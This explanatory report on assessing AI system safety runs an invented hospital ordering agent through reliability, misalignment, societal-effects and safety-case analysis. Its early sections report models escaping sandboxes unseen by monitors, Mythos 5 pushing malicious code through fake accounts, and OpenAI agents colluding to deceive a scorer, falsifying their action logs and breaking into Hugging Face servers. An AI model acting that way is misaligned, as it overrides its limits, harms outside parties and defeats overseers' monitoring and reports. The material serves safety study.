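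In another of its tests, models tried to escape from a sandbox (a closed-off environment) while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the least protected sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped unnoticed in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps.

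These results make it hard for a developer to argue that a leading model is unable to scheme. In cybersecurity, it is also hard to argue that the model is unable to do harm, for the reasons given in the misuse assessment. The developer can still argue from its safeguards, but only if its monitors see more than a list of actions. The safety assessment therefore depends more on the model's tendencies.

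Evidence about tendencies is harder to get. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* points out that a capability test shows what a model can do, whereas an alignment test has to show whether it will misbehave. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had models act as research assistants inside a simulated AI company, where they could sabotage safety research. The study found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models, though two frequently refused to take part in the research. AISI later found that Claude Mythos Preview continued sabotage about twice as often as Claude Opus 4.6, while the newer Opus 4.7 did not appear to share the problem.

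### When a model suspects a test

All these results come from staged situations, and models increasingly suspect that the situations are staged. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

Using tests to predict how a model will behave in ordinary use assumes that it behaves the same way in both. Suppose the company in the example runs 1,000 staged situations and its model behaves well in all of them. The 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 0.3% on its rate of misbehaviour. But if the model suspects a test in 960 of them, and behaves well there only for that reason, only the other 40 count and the bound rises to 7.5%. Even those 40 may be unrepresentative, since the model could have recognised a test without writing that it had.

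This is the worst case. A model may suspect a test without being sure of it, and a well-behaved model can notice a test and carry on as usual. The tests would also remain informative if the model suspected a test just as often in ordinary use. An assessor therefore needs to know how much the suspicion changes the model's behavior.

Anthropic has measured part of this. Its researchers examine a model's internal activity during each test conversation, and a second model scores from 1 to 10 how much awareness of being tested shaped the first model's behavior. A score of 6 or more means the awareness was connected to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's conversations scored at least 6, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. The post objects that Anthropic gives little or no indication of whether the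 awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

It can make a model behave worse. In July 2026, UK AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network and left its internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the most serious run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The attempt caused no real-world harm.

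Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, repeated the exercise in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model suspects a simulation. This is sound advice, because a model that mistakes a real person for a simulated one will do real damage. Good behaviour deserves less weight when the model has the same suspicion.

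Newer models have behaved better in such tests, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement. More tests of the same kind won't settle this. Records of real use are more useful if someone reviews them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a 24-hour alignment review before using it widely inside the company, but that the most concerning behaviour appeared only afterwards, in monitored use. The hospital group could also build its tests from real past prescriptions and emails, which an agent would find harder to distinguish from normal work.

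### Why Anthropic rates the risk as low

In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk that misalignment in Anthropic's models will lead to a catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". The company raised the rating to "low" in August 2026, citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. It kept the rating at "low" when it released Mythos 5.2 in November, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agreed with that rating.

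The underlying argument is in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. It considers eight routes to catastrophe, such as sabotaging safety research, poisoning the training data of later models, or a model copying its own weights to outside computers. The forum post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains how the report then deals with three kinds of misalignment:

- Anthropic has seen some misalignment already, but expects it to do little harm because the models seem to be trying too hard to complete their tasks.
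- Unknown misalignment that appears only in particular situations could exist, but current models would have to get too many things right to turn it into a catastrophe, and Anthropic would probably catch them.
- Unknown, severe misalignment that affects nearly everything a model does is very unlikely, because training and testing would probably have revealed it. If it did exist, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe.

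For the most dangerous kind, then, Anthropic relies mainly on the sort of argument that Balesni and colleagues wanted to use only as support.

Much of the case depends on the further claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight on purpose. A lack of warning signs is good evidence that nothing is wrong if a model can't hide what it does, but much weaker evidence if it can.

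One test result for Mythos 5.2 supports the rating. In a deliberately weakened sandbox, the model used outside credentials or files in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, Help Net Security reported in November. But Anthropic acknowledged that the model more often voices suspicion that it is being tested than other recent Claude models do, which makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

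The UK institute's result of 45% is compatible with Anthropic's 3.1%, because the institute measured how well the model could escape unnoticed when it tried, while Anthropic measured how often it crossed a boundary unasked. But the institute's result, which appeared three weeks after the rating, does weaken the claim about covert capabilities. "Low" still seems a fair description, since the model rarely misbehaves and a monitor caught its most elaborate escapes. However, the rating is a judgement, and no one has measured the probability behind it.

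The rating is also of limited use to the hospital group. The eight routes involve AI developers and major governments, so a model could divert a ward's morphine for years without taking any of them. The group can use the company's tests as background, but it has to make its own argument about orders and patients.

### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one specified weakness. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another and had switched off the filters that normally block hacking. The test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into in the specified way, so OpenAI had unintentionally given many agents an impossible task.

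METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how some agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and noticed traces of other agents in a software store they all used. One of them turned part of the store into a message board, where about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files over the next five days.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the right answer to any task. They didn't submit the answers, because they believed the scoring program would also check how they had got them. OpenAI had not set up such a check. The agents divided up the work of deceiving the scoring program, and a few gave assignments to hundreds of others. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chances of passing, because the results would help the rest.

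The attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, grew out of this work. The agents hoped to find details there about how the scoring worked. About 700 took part and gained access to the company's servers. Of the 533 agents already active on the board for some time when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they thought it would help the group's research and were generally inclined to help other agents.

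Some agents also falsified the record of their own actions. METR found this in about 7% of the transcripts. These were all small trials, apparently meant to fool the scoring program rather than people. A safety case that relies on such records needs evidence that the agents can't edit them.

The investigators had six days at OpenAI and more material than they could read. They left most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, although about 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of that model, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. The other 95% or so were copies of an unreleased research model, which METR could not question. The main sequence of events is well supported because the investigators could check the board's messages against the transcripts, but METR's account of the agents' motives is less certain.

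### How separate assessments could each miss it

METR did not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, but its account is detailed enough to show what four competent assessments could have overlooked.

An alignment assessment usually tests one agent at a time. An agent working alone on an impossible task might have tried to cheat and failed. METR believes that even long-running single agents of similar ability could not have achieved some of what the group did. Testing one agent alone also can't show whether it would sacrifice its own score for other agents. A developer that assesses only the models it plans to release would have left out the research model that made up most of the attack.

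A security assessment looks mainly for outsiders and disloyal staff. The store was not built to keep its users apart, so the agents could post their messages using only the permission they needed to install software. An access review might therefore have found nothing wrong.

Assessors checking reliability might have noticed the impossible tasks, but they would have treated them as a flaw that lowers scores. In this case, the tasks gave hundreds of agents a shared reason to cheat. Assessors checking for misuse would have had no one to assess, because no person wanted the attack.

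OpenAI later disclosed that its agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, which was a warning sign. In a log organised around single models, a board where agents swap tips could seem odd but harmless. Someone who knew about both the boards and the weak separation in the software store would have had more reason to worry.

The UK institute's own incident also combined two failures: Mythos 5 ignored the limits of its task, and the open internet connection let it reach real people. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests. It then restricted internet access, began monitoring tests as they run and reconsidered how it designs them, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) adds that a test environment must prevent harm whether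 or not the model behaves as expected. In Balesni and colleagues' terms, testers should be able to make the claim about safeguards before they investigate the model's tendencies.

The hospital group can look for the same combination on a small scale. Suppose each of its six hospitals runs a copy of the agent, and all six copies can comment on a shared stock list. Testing one copy wouldn't show what the six do together, and an access review would find only permitted comments. The group could run all six in an isolated test version of the system, ask them to order a drug that no wholesaler has in stock, and have a pharmacist and a security engineer read the comments together.

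## Assessing effects on society

Some harms appear only at the scale of a whole society, after many people have used AI systems for years and changed their habits. The hospital group can test six copies of its agent together, but it can't reproduce a country's schools, hospitals and labour market in an isolated test system.

Großmann gives the example of a program that predicts where crime will occur, which leads the police to send more officers there. The extra officers observe more crime, and their reports are fed back into the program. It then predicts more crime in the same area, and the police send still more officers. This loop can keep escalating even if officers record crime accurately wherever they go. A test on last year's data would not reveal it, because the program's predictions can't change where officers went last year.

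AI can also cause harm by making a harmless action very easy to repeat. Before AI, anyone could send a public office hundreds of comments on a planned law, but few people had the time. A model that writes polite, accurate comments passes any test that checks its answers one at a time, yet thousands of such comments can overwhelm the office.

To find such harms, an assessor has to study people and institutions as well as the model. The best method depends on how the harm comes about.

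### Dependence that erodes skill

People hand a task to an AI system because it saves time. With less practice, they get worse at the task or never learn it. They then find it harder to notice the system's errors, and so depend on it more.

The best-known evidence comes from a school experiment reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024). Nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms at a Turkish high school took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. According to Knowledge at Wharton, one group practised with an ordinary chatbot, the second with a tutor that gave hints designed with teachers' help, and the third without AI.

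Students with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better during practice than those without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without AI. *An ODeL-based teacher professional development framework for teacher-facilitated human–AI collaboration* notes that the AI tutor with safeguards largely avoided this loss. A developer that looked only at the practice results would have concluded that the ordinary chatbot helped students learn.

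*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) found a similar pattern. Participants with AI help did better on the first 12 problems, but once the help stopped, they solved fewer problems than the control group and skipped more. In the first experiment, participants who couldn't do basic fractions could pass the screening by submitting the AI's answers, so the AI group may have included weaker participants. The researchers designed a second experiment to rule this out.

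*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) looked for the effect in ordinary use, across millions of interactions on a commercial learning platform. It compared problems that students can easily give to a chatbot, such as word problems, with problems that they can't, such as graphing problems. FutureEd's *From the Field* reports that by late 2025, high school students were spending 31% less time on word problems but about as long as before on graphing problems. Fifth graders' times were essentially unchanged. A general loss of interest in mathematics is unlikely to explain the high school results, since it should have affected both kinds of problem.

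Other studies show that AI help can improve learning. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an experiment with 274 participants, in which those who saw hints written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with about 2% for those without help. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* also reports benefits from an AI mentor that was not allowed to give answers. Whether AI help improves learning seems to depend largely on whether the tool leaves the user some of the work.

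All these studies concern people who were still learning. An experienced pharmacist already has the skill and may lose it slowly or hardly at all, so the 17% doesn't apply to hospitals. A pharmacist who has worked with the agent since the first day on the job is more like the students. In either case, the assessor should measure how well people work both with and without the agent.

### Work and bargaining power

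When AI can do a task, an employer may hire fewer people for it. This is likely to affect beginners first, because employers often give them routine work such as organising data and drafting documents. If companies stop hiring beginners, they will later have fewer experienced people who can check the AI's work.

Using pension records and a labour force survey, the Bank of Korea found that Koreans aged 15 to 29 had 285,000 fewer jobs in June 2026 than in June 2022, according to IANS's *AI exposed sectors see sharp drop in youth employment* (2026). Industries highly exposed to AI accounted for 268,000 of the lost jobs. People in their fifties gained 230,000 jobs over the same period, 173,000 of them in exposed industries, so these industries were not losing jobs in every age group.

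The figures don't establish that AI caused the losses. Oh Samil, head of the bank's employment research team, said it was hard to conclude that AI was the main cause (홍, 2026, *AI 시대, 먼저 사라진 청년 일자리…4년간 26만개 감소*). Oh thinks AI speeds up or amplifies changes that were already under way. Companies had long preferred experienced staff, and remote work gave juniors fewer chances to learn from colleagues. Digital companies had also hired heavily during the pandemic, so a count that starts in 2022 may partly measure a return to normal.

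One comparison in the study suggests that AI reduced youth employment. Xinhua's *AI proliferation threatens S. Korean youth jobs, central bank report warns* (2026) reports that youth employment fell sharply in industries that used AI mainly to replace human tasks, but only to a limited extent where AI assisted workers. But companies choose how to use AI, and those that automate may have been planning to cut junior jobs anyway. A stronger study would follow similar companies that adopted AI at different times.

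The evidence from other countries is less clear. OECD's *Young people, labour markets and AI* (2026) finds that young people face a harder job market across its member countries, but that current evidence does not show that AI is responsible, since the trend began before ChatGPT. *Chip-led growth, AI erode youth job quality* (Jun, 2026) reports that more young Koreans have entered temporary or daily work since 2023. The Bank of Korea, which returned to the subject in October, blamed AI together with rigid employment rules and an economy driven by chip making, which creates few regular jobs.

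Counting jobs also misses the loss of bargaining power. A strike puts pressure on an employer that can't easily replace the strikers. If AI could do their work, a strike would put less pressure on the employer, even if nobody had lost a job. An assessor would therefore also have to track wages and working conditions.

### Failures shared through a common supplier

When many institutions rely on the same supplier, an outage can stop all of them at once, and a faulty update can make them all commit the same error. The Financial Stability Board found that a few suppliers dominate the generative AI supply chain. Its finding concerns finance, but hospitals can face the same problem.

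Suppose 100 hospitals each lose their ordering agent on 1% of days, and neighbouring hospitals can cover for up to five at a time (these figures are invented). If the failures are independent, six or more hospitals lose their agents on the same day about once every five years. If all 100 depend on one supplier that fails on 1% of days, they all lose their agents on the same day three or four times a year. An assessor who looked at only one hospital would see the same failure rate in both cases.

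A correlation of only 0.1 between failures at 100 hospitals makes the variance of the daily number of failures about 11 times as large as it would be if the failures were independent. This calculation uses the same correction for correlated results as the reliability assessment.

An assessor can reduce this risk by tracing what each supplier depends on. Two products from different companies may run on the same model or in the same data centre, which would make one a poor backup for the other. The hospital group can also practise working for a day without the agent. The group can't find out what every other hospital uses, so a health regulator would need to keep a list of this.

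### Competition that cuts safety work

In Saeri and colleagues' definition of competitive dynamics, AI developers and states each hurry to gain an advantage, which makes them more likely to release unsafe systems. A careful developer bears the losses from a delay, while much of the benefit goes to other people.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a month of extra testing would prevent an expected $50 million of harm, including $5 million to the developer itself. The tests cost $4 million, and customers worth $20 million leave for a rival that doesn't wait. The developer loses $19 million by testing, although society as a whole would benefit. If the law required every developer to run the same tests, customers would have no faster rival to go to, and each developer would gain $1 million from testing. Making developers pay for the full $50 million of harm would also make the tests worthwhile,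 even for a developer whose rivals skipped them.

The experts in the Delphi study ranked competition among the most severe AI risks, but their ratings don't measure how much testing developers have cut. A company's records would be better evidence, because they could show how many days of testing staff planned and how many they got, who approved any exceptions, and whether a failed test ever delayed a release. If no release has ever been delayed, either every test went well or the results had little influence on the schedule.

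### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Each of these mechanisms can do limited damage by itself. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that similar pressures could together cost humanity its influence over its own future, without any AI system trying to seize power. Their argument has six premises:

1. Economies, states and cultures broadly serve people, but not automatically.
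2. People keep them that way on purpose, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and also because these systems need human work and thought.
3. If AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where these systems already reward harmful results, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems influence one another, so problems in one can make the others worse.
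6. If they all drift away from human interests, people could lose the power to command resources or shape events, and eventually even the means to survive.

States that live on oil revenue illustrate the third premise. They depend less on taxes from their citizens, so they have less reason to listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues expect something similar if governments come to rely on taxes from AI companies. Paying citizens an income from those taxes would help them in the short term but would also make them dependent on a state that no longer needed their work.

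The forum post *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* objects that people would still own the companies and machines. If nobody earned wages, all income would go to the owners of capital, who are human. Power might then become concentrated in very few hands, but the post argues that humanity as a whole would probably lose it only if the AI systems were misaligned. It guesses that humanity losing all power even with alignment solved is about a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

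This objection is stronger against the sixth premise than against the rest. Even if it is right, most people could still lose their influence, and it may matter little to them whether a few owners or the AI systems gain it. Owners also depend on the state to enforce their property rights, and Kulveit and colleagues expect the state to drift away from human interests too.

The post also argues that a slow process gives people time to notice and respond, with AI's help. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises gradual scenarios for including the feedback that makes matters worse but leaving out the feedback that would slow them down, such as people organising, protesting and changing laws. Kulveit and colleagues answer that companies can use their growing wealth to influence voters and governments, which makes such resistance harder. Jedlička also doubts that society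 would adjust smoothly, because the mere expectation of very powerful AI could cause serious social conflict, just as a rumour can ruin a healthy bank if enough customers withdraw their money.

Another objection in the post is that handing decisions to AI may be good for people if the AI is aligned and more competent than they are. That is plausible for many decisions, so the share of decisions AI makes is an incomplete measure of harm. An assessor would also need to know whether people can still reverse those decisions.

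The early premises are easier to check than the last one. Workers in the United States have received about 60% of national income for over a century, so a lasting fall would support the argument. Kulveit and colleagues also propose tracking AI's share of the economy, the fraction of major company decisions made mainly by AI, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. Economic growth alone would be a poor warning sign, since it could continue while people lost control of the economy. The Korean figures fit the early premises, but four years of youth employment data from one country are very weak evidence for the conclusion.

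### Who can support which claim

Qiao and colleagues propose dividing responsibility according to what each party actually controls, what it knows and how it can respond. This gives developers a limited but real share of the work:

| Claim | Who can support it | Evidence or measure |
|---|---|---|
| Students learn at least as much with the tutor as without it | The developer, with a few schools | Staged release with a comparison group and an exam without AI |
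| Users are not losing control of important decisions | The developer, for its own users | Monitoring of real conversations |
| The tutor does not complete homework for children | The developer, for its own product | Limits built into the product, and attempts to get around them |
| One supplier's failure would not stop many hospitals | A health regulator | A list of shared suppliers, and practice outages |
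| AI is not shutting young people out of work | A government | Employment and wage records linked to companies' use of AI |
| Developers do not gain by skipping tests | Governments | Common testing rules, or liability for harm |

Staged release can reveal slow effects only if each stage lasts long enough for them to appear. A software fault may show up within two weeks, but a loss of skill could take a school year.

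*Who's in Charge?* (2026) is an example of usage monitoring that looks for signs of disempowerment in people's actual use of language models. It treats following a model's advice as harmless in itself, so a developer can't measure disempowerment just by counting how often users agree with its model. Monitoring also covers only the people who use a product, so it misses others whom the product affects, such as an applicant who wasn't hired because the company had bought it.

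Chin concludes that much of the work on a slow loss of human control has to take place downstream, in how society adopts AI and whether people can still meet their basic needs. Governments may not be ready to do their part. Fewer than 30% of the 24 countries that Qiao and colleagues assessed had fairly stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses.

### Do these effects belong in a product's safety assessment?

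Some people would leave social effects out of a product's safety assessment. Nobody can trace a national fall in hiring to one chatbot, so a developer could neither prove nor disprove that its product contributed. If one company held back, its customers could go to a rival and society might gain nothing. A company that tried to decide how quickly a country should automate would also be making a political decision nobody elected it to make. Google DeepMind's safety plan leaves out structural risks partly because a developer is poorly placed to remedy them.

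A related view treats AI as a normal technology whose effects depend on how people and institutions use it. Großmann agrees but adds that institutions also change in response to AI. For example, a hospital that has reduced its staff because its AI agent works well can't bring back careful human checks overnight. Großmann also responds to the objection that safety work should concentrate on catastrophes, arguing that small changes can combine in a complex society, so nobody can be sure in advance which ones will lead to a catastrophe.

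The school experiment supports including at least some of these effects. Both chatbots were for the same students, but the one designed to give hints largely avoided the harm. The designer made that choice and could measure its consequences. Similarly, carmakers have to measure exhaust emissions, though nobody expects them to prove that cars won't empty town centres.

A product's assessment should therefore cover the effects that its design can change and its developer can measure. It should also list its assumptions about other effects and name the authority that monitors each one. The critics are right that a developer can't vouch for national employment, but the assessment should identify any important assumption that no authority is monitoring.

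### When pharmacists stop reading the drafts

Suppose the hospital agent has worked well for a year, and pharmacists now approve most drafts at a glance. A test with planted errors shows that they miss 30% of wrong strengths, up from 5% (these figures are invented). The agent still produces six dangerous drafts a year, and the list of permitted strengths still lets 0.6 of them through. But 0.18 a year now reach a ward, almost twice the limit of 0.1.

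Management has noticed that pharmacists approve drafts quickly and has cut the number on each shift from five to three. Each pharmacist now has about 667 drafts a day to review, or 43 seconds per draft without a break. Telling them to be more careful won't help much. The group needs to bring back staff or send fewer drafts to each pharmacist before it can rely on the check again.

The company that supplies the model can help by changing the screen so that pharmacists enter the strength they expect for a dangerous drug before they see the agent's choice. This keeps them in practice, much as the hint-giving tutor did for the students. The group can test the new screen by introducing it on half its wards, chosen at random, and comparing how many planted errors the pharmacists in each half catch. After three months, pharmacists from both halves could prepare a set of practice orders without the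 agent. If the new screen preserves their skill, those who used it should make fewer mistakes.

Neither the company nor the hospital group can see whether the same thing is happening elsewhere. Suppose ten other groups use the same agent and the same wholesaler, whose staff query any order that looks unusual compared with other hospitals' orders. If a change in the catalogue misleads every copy of the agent on the same morning, all the orders will be wrong in the same way, so none will look unusual. A health regulator could require the groups to report their miss rates and near misses. It could also require wholesalers to also compare each order with that hospital's past orders. The hospital group can already add "Pharmacists approve drafts unread" to its hazard log, and make the chief pharmacist responsible for the measurements and the medical director responsible for staffing.

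## Combining the parts into a safety case

The hospital group now has a hazard log, a year's count of wrong drafts, a test of its pharmacists, a proof about its ordering program and the company's reports on the model. None of these alone establishes that the agent is safe enough to use, and they depend on each other. The estimate of how many wrong orders reach a ward is unreliable if somebody can secretly edit the list of permitted strengths. The proof that every order needs a pharmacist's approval offers little protection if pharmacists approve drafts without reading them. Someone has to combine the findings into one argument and look for where it could fail.

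### Checklist, thresholds or safety case

A checklist records whether people took certain steps. It is quick to fill in and easy for an outsider to verify, but a completed step may achieve nothing. The entry "a pharmacist approves every order" would still be ticked even if pharmacists missed 30% of orders with the wrong strength.

A framework of capability thresholds is a developer's policy for all its models. It may not explain why a model just below a threshold, such as one that breaks into 4 practice networks when the limit is 5, is safe enough to sell.

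A safety case covers one system and has to explain why its risk is acceptable. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) stresses that a safety case is an argument about outcomes. Following a standard or running the best available tests counts only if the case explains why this keeps the risk acceptable. A developer can build a safety case on its safety framework, but the case then has to justify the framework's thresholds as well.

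| | Checklist | Capability thresholds | Safety case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | One procedure or product | All of a developer's models | One system in one setting |
| Contains | Steps that people completed | Test results that trigger safeguards | Reasons to believe the risk is acceptable |
| Main strength | Easy to verify | Commits the developer before the results are in | Makes the links between findings visible |
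| Main weakness | A completed step may not reduce the risk | The thresholds may be in the wrong place | Costly to write and review, and open to bias |

Regulators face a similar choice between fixed rules and safety cases. Buhl and colleagues note that rules are clearer and easier to enforce consistently, but they go out of date and give developers no reason to do more than the minimum. With safety cases, developers choose their own methods, but the regulator has to judge every argument separately, and a poor one may pass. Buhl and colleagues consider safety cases worthwhile for the highest-risk AI systems, partly because nobody yet knows which fixed rules would make them safe.

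### British origins

Britain developed safety cases in response to industrial disasters. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) lists the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988. Companies had traditionally shown that a plant was safe by following detailed design rules, which gave them little reason to examine the plant as a whole. The nuclear industry changed first, when a 1965 law required operators to create and maintain safety cases. After Piper Alpha, Lord Cullen's inquiry recommended them for offshore platforms too.

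Wilkinson, who worked for the British offshore regulator in the 1990s, explains in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* why rules alone would not have been enough. Even similar-looking platforms differed in design and equipment, many different companies ran them, and rules could not keep up with new technology. Under the new system, the operator made the safety argument for its own platform and the regulator challenged that argument. Cullen also kept some fixed rules.

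Safety cases appeal for AI partly because AI models also differ from one another and change quickly. The scrutiny that regulators give safety cases in other industries is harder to reproduce. Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2024 that AI developers and regulators still had to build the capacity to review such cases.

### The four components

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. They sketch one for a model that anyone with a free account can use. The objective is to keep the chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people below one in 10 million a year. No test could show this directly, because under the 3/n rule that would take 30 million years without such an event. The argument is therefore that the model lacks the abilities needed to cause one. The evidence includes test results and a report from outside red teamers. The scope allows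 for a year of expected improvement in how people use the model, after which the developer has to write a new case.

For the hospital agent, the four components might look like this (all figures for the hospital in this section are invented):

- Objective: the agent's orders have at most a 1% chance a year of killing a patient.
- Scope: six hospitals, the present version of the model, a pharmacist's approval for every order, and five pharmacists on each shift.
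- Arguments: one for each hazard in the log, and one that the log is complete enough.
- Evidence: records of drafts, tests with planted errors, the proof about the ordering program, and the company's reports.

The scope of a safety case matters as much as its other parts. When management cut each shift from five pharmacists to three, the safety case no longer covered the agent, even though nobody had changed the agent.

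### Writing the argument down

Claims-arguments-evidence (CAE) is one of two common notations for safety cases. Goemans and colleagues use it to argue that a model can't assist cyberattacks. In CAE, an author can break a claim into smaller ones, replace it with a similar claim that is easier to test, or support it directly with evidence.

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) work through part of that argument in detail. One claim is that the developer would need at most seven days to detect a new kind of cyberattack and take its model offline. They break it into three claims: monitoring detects the attack within one day, staff revise the safety case within the next five, and the model goes offline within one more. These add up to seven days only if each step starts as soon as the previous one ends. Barrett and colleagues state this condition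 as a separate "side-claim" so that a reviewer can question it.

Objections, or defeaters, go into the same diagram. Suppose the hospital group claims that its pharmacists catch 95% of wrong drafts. A ward where they catch only 70% would be evidence against the claim. A mistake in counting the results would weaken the evidence for it. If the pharmacists knew the date of the test, the count could be accurate but still show little about how many wrong drafts they catch on an ordinary day. When a claim faces an objection, that claim and every claim above it count as unsupported until someone answers the objection or the group openly accepts it as a remaining doubt.

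Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) uses the word "goals" for claims and "solutions" for evidence. It also has symbols for the strategy that links a goal to its sub-goals and for the context that defines the terms. Feakins and colleagues report that by 2014, three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in GSN. Hawkins demonstrates the notation on an insulin infusion pump. The top goal is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use. The context identifies the pump, defines routine use by the user's guide, and defines "adequately safe" as having every hazard reduced as far as reasonably practicable. The strategy is to address each hazard in the log separately, which gives three sub-goals, one each for low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. The safety case's writer keeps dividing goals until evidence can support each one directly.

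Hawkins recommends separating the argument about risk from the reasons for confidence in it. For example, the claim that the pump stops when insulin flows too fast belongs in the risk argument. The claim that a competent engineer tested this is a reason for confidence, so it goes in a separate document, with a marker in the main diagram. Mixing the two produces long, rambling cases in which readers lose track of the hazards.

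The notation of a safety case matters less than its content. AISI expects most of the crucial details to depend on scientific debate about the experiments, whatever structure developers use.

### The hospital agent's case

The group has brought back the pharmacists it had cut, and a new test with planted errors puts their miss rate back at 5%, with an upper limit of 8%. The main branch of the case, for hazard H1, then runs as follows:

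- G1. The agent is acceptably safe for ordering medicines in the six hospitals.
  - Strategy: address each hazard in the log.
  - G2. Wrong-strength orders have at most a 1% chance a year of killing a patient.
    - G3. The agent drafts at most 12 dangerous orders a year. Evidence: a year's records, which contain 6.
    - G4. The list of permitted strengths lets at most one in ten of them through. Evidence: a trial of the list on past wrong drafts.
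    - G5. Pharmacists miss at most 8% of those. Evidence: the planted errors.
    - G6. At most one in ten of the orders that reach a ward kills a patient. Evidence: the judgement of senior doctors.

G3 allows for 12 dangerous drafts rather than the 6 counted, because a system with a true rate of almost 12 a year would still produce 6 or fewer in about one year out of twenty. Multiplying the four upper limits gives 12 × 0.1 × 0.08 × 0.1 = 0.0096, or just under 1%. The group's best estimates give about 0.3%. G6 has the weakest support, because only two such orders reached a ward in the 20 years before the group had the agent, too few to estimate how often they kill.

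The other assessments feed into the case in the same way:

| Part | Claim | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Fewer than 0.1 dangerous orders a year reach a ward | Planted errors and a year of records | Holds only at the present staffing and workload |
| Misuse | The agent does not make it easier for staff to steal drugs | Comparison of each ward's orders with the doses its patients received | A thief who starts small may never stand out |
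| Security | A hijacked agent cannot send an order by itself | Proof that the ordering program requires approval | An intruder could replace the program or edit the list |
| Misalignment | The agent does not try to get dangerous drafts approved | The company's tests, and a trial of all six copies together | The model may recognise tests; in a trial, 40 of 200 deliberate attempts succeeded |
| Effects on staff | Pharmacists keep the skill to spot errors | Practice orders that they prepare without the agent | Three months may be too short to reveal a slow decline |

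Several of these weaknesses affect other rows. The 5% miss rate comes from errors that nobody had tried to disguise, so it is weak evidence about a misaligned agent. The diagram shows the whole argument, so the group can trace the consequences of a change. If the miss rate rises back to 30%, G5 is false, the argument for G2 fails, and the group can't claim that the agent is acceptably safe until somebody repairs the argument or the ward's procedures.

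Some evidence also needs its own argument. When a red team finds nothing, AISI wants reasons to believe that the team would have found a problem if one existed. The group needs such reasons for the trial of the six copies, in which a pharmacist and an engineer found nothing suspicious in the comments.

### Adding up the hazards

Suppose the group has arguments like the one for G2 for four more hazards: outdated doses, excessive orders, late deliveries and tampering by outsiders. Each argument puts the chance of a death at no more than 1% a year, and the person responsible for each hazard reports that it meets the limit. But the limit applies to the agent as a whole. The chance that at least one of the five hazards kills someone can be as high as the sum of their chances:

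P(at least one) ≤ 1% + 1% + 1% + 1% + 1% = 5%

The group has therefore shown only that the risk is at most 5%, which does not meet the 1% limit. Assuming that the hazards are independent would lower this bound to just 4.9% (1 − 0.99⁵). The true risk may well be lower, because each 1% is an upper bound.

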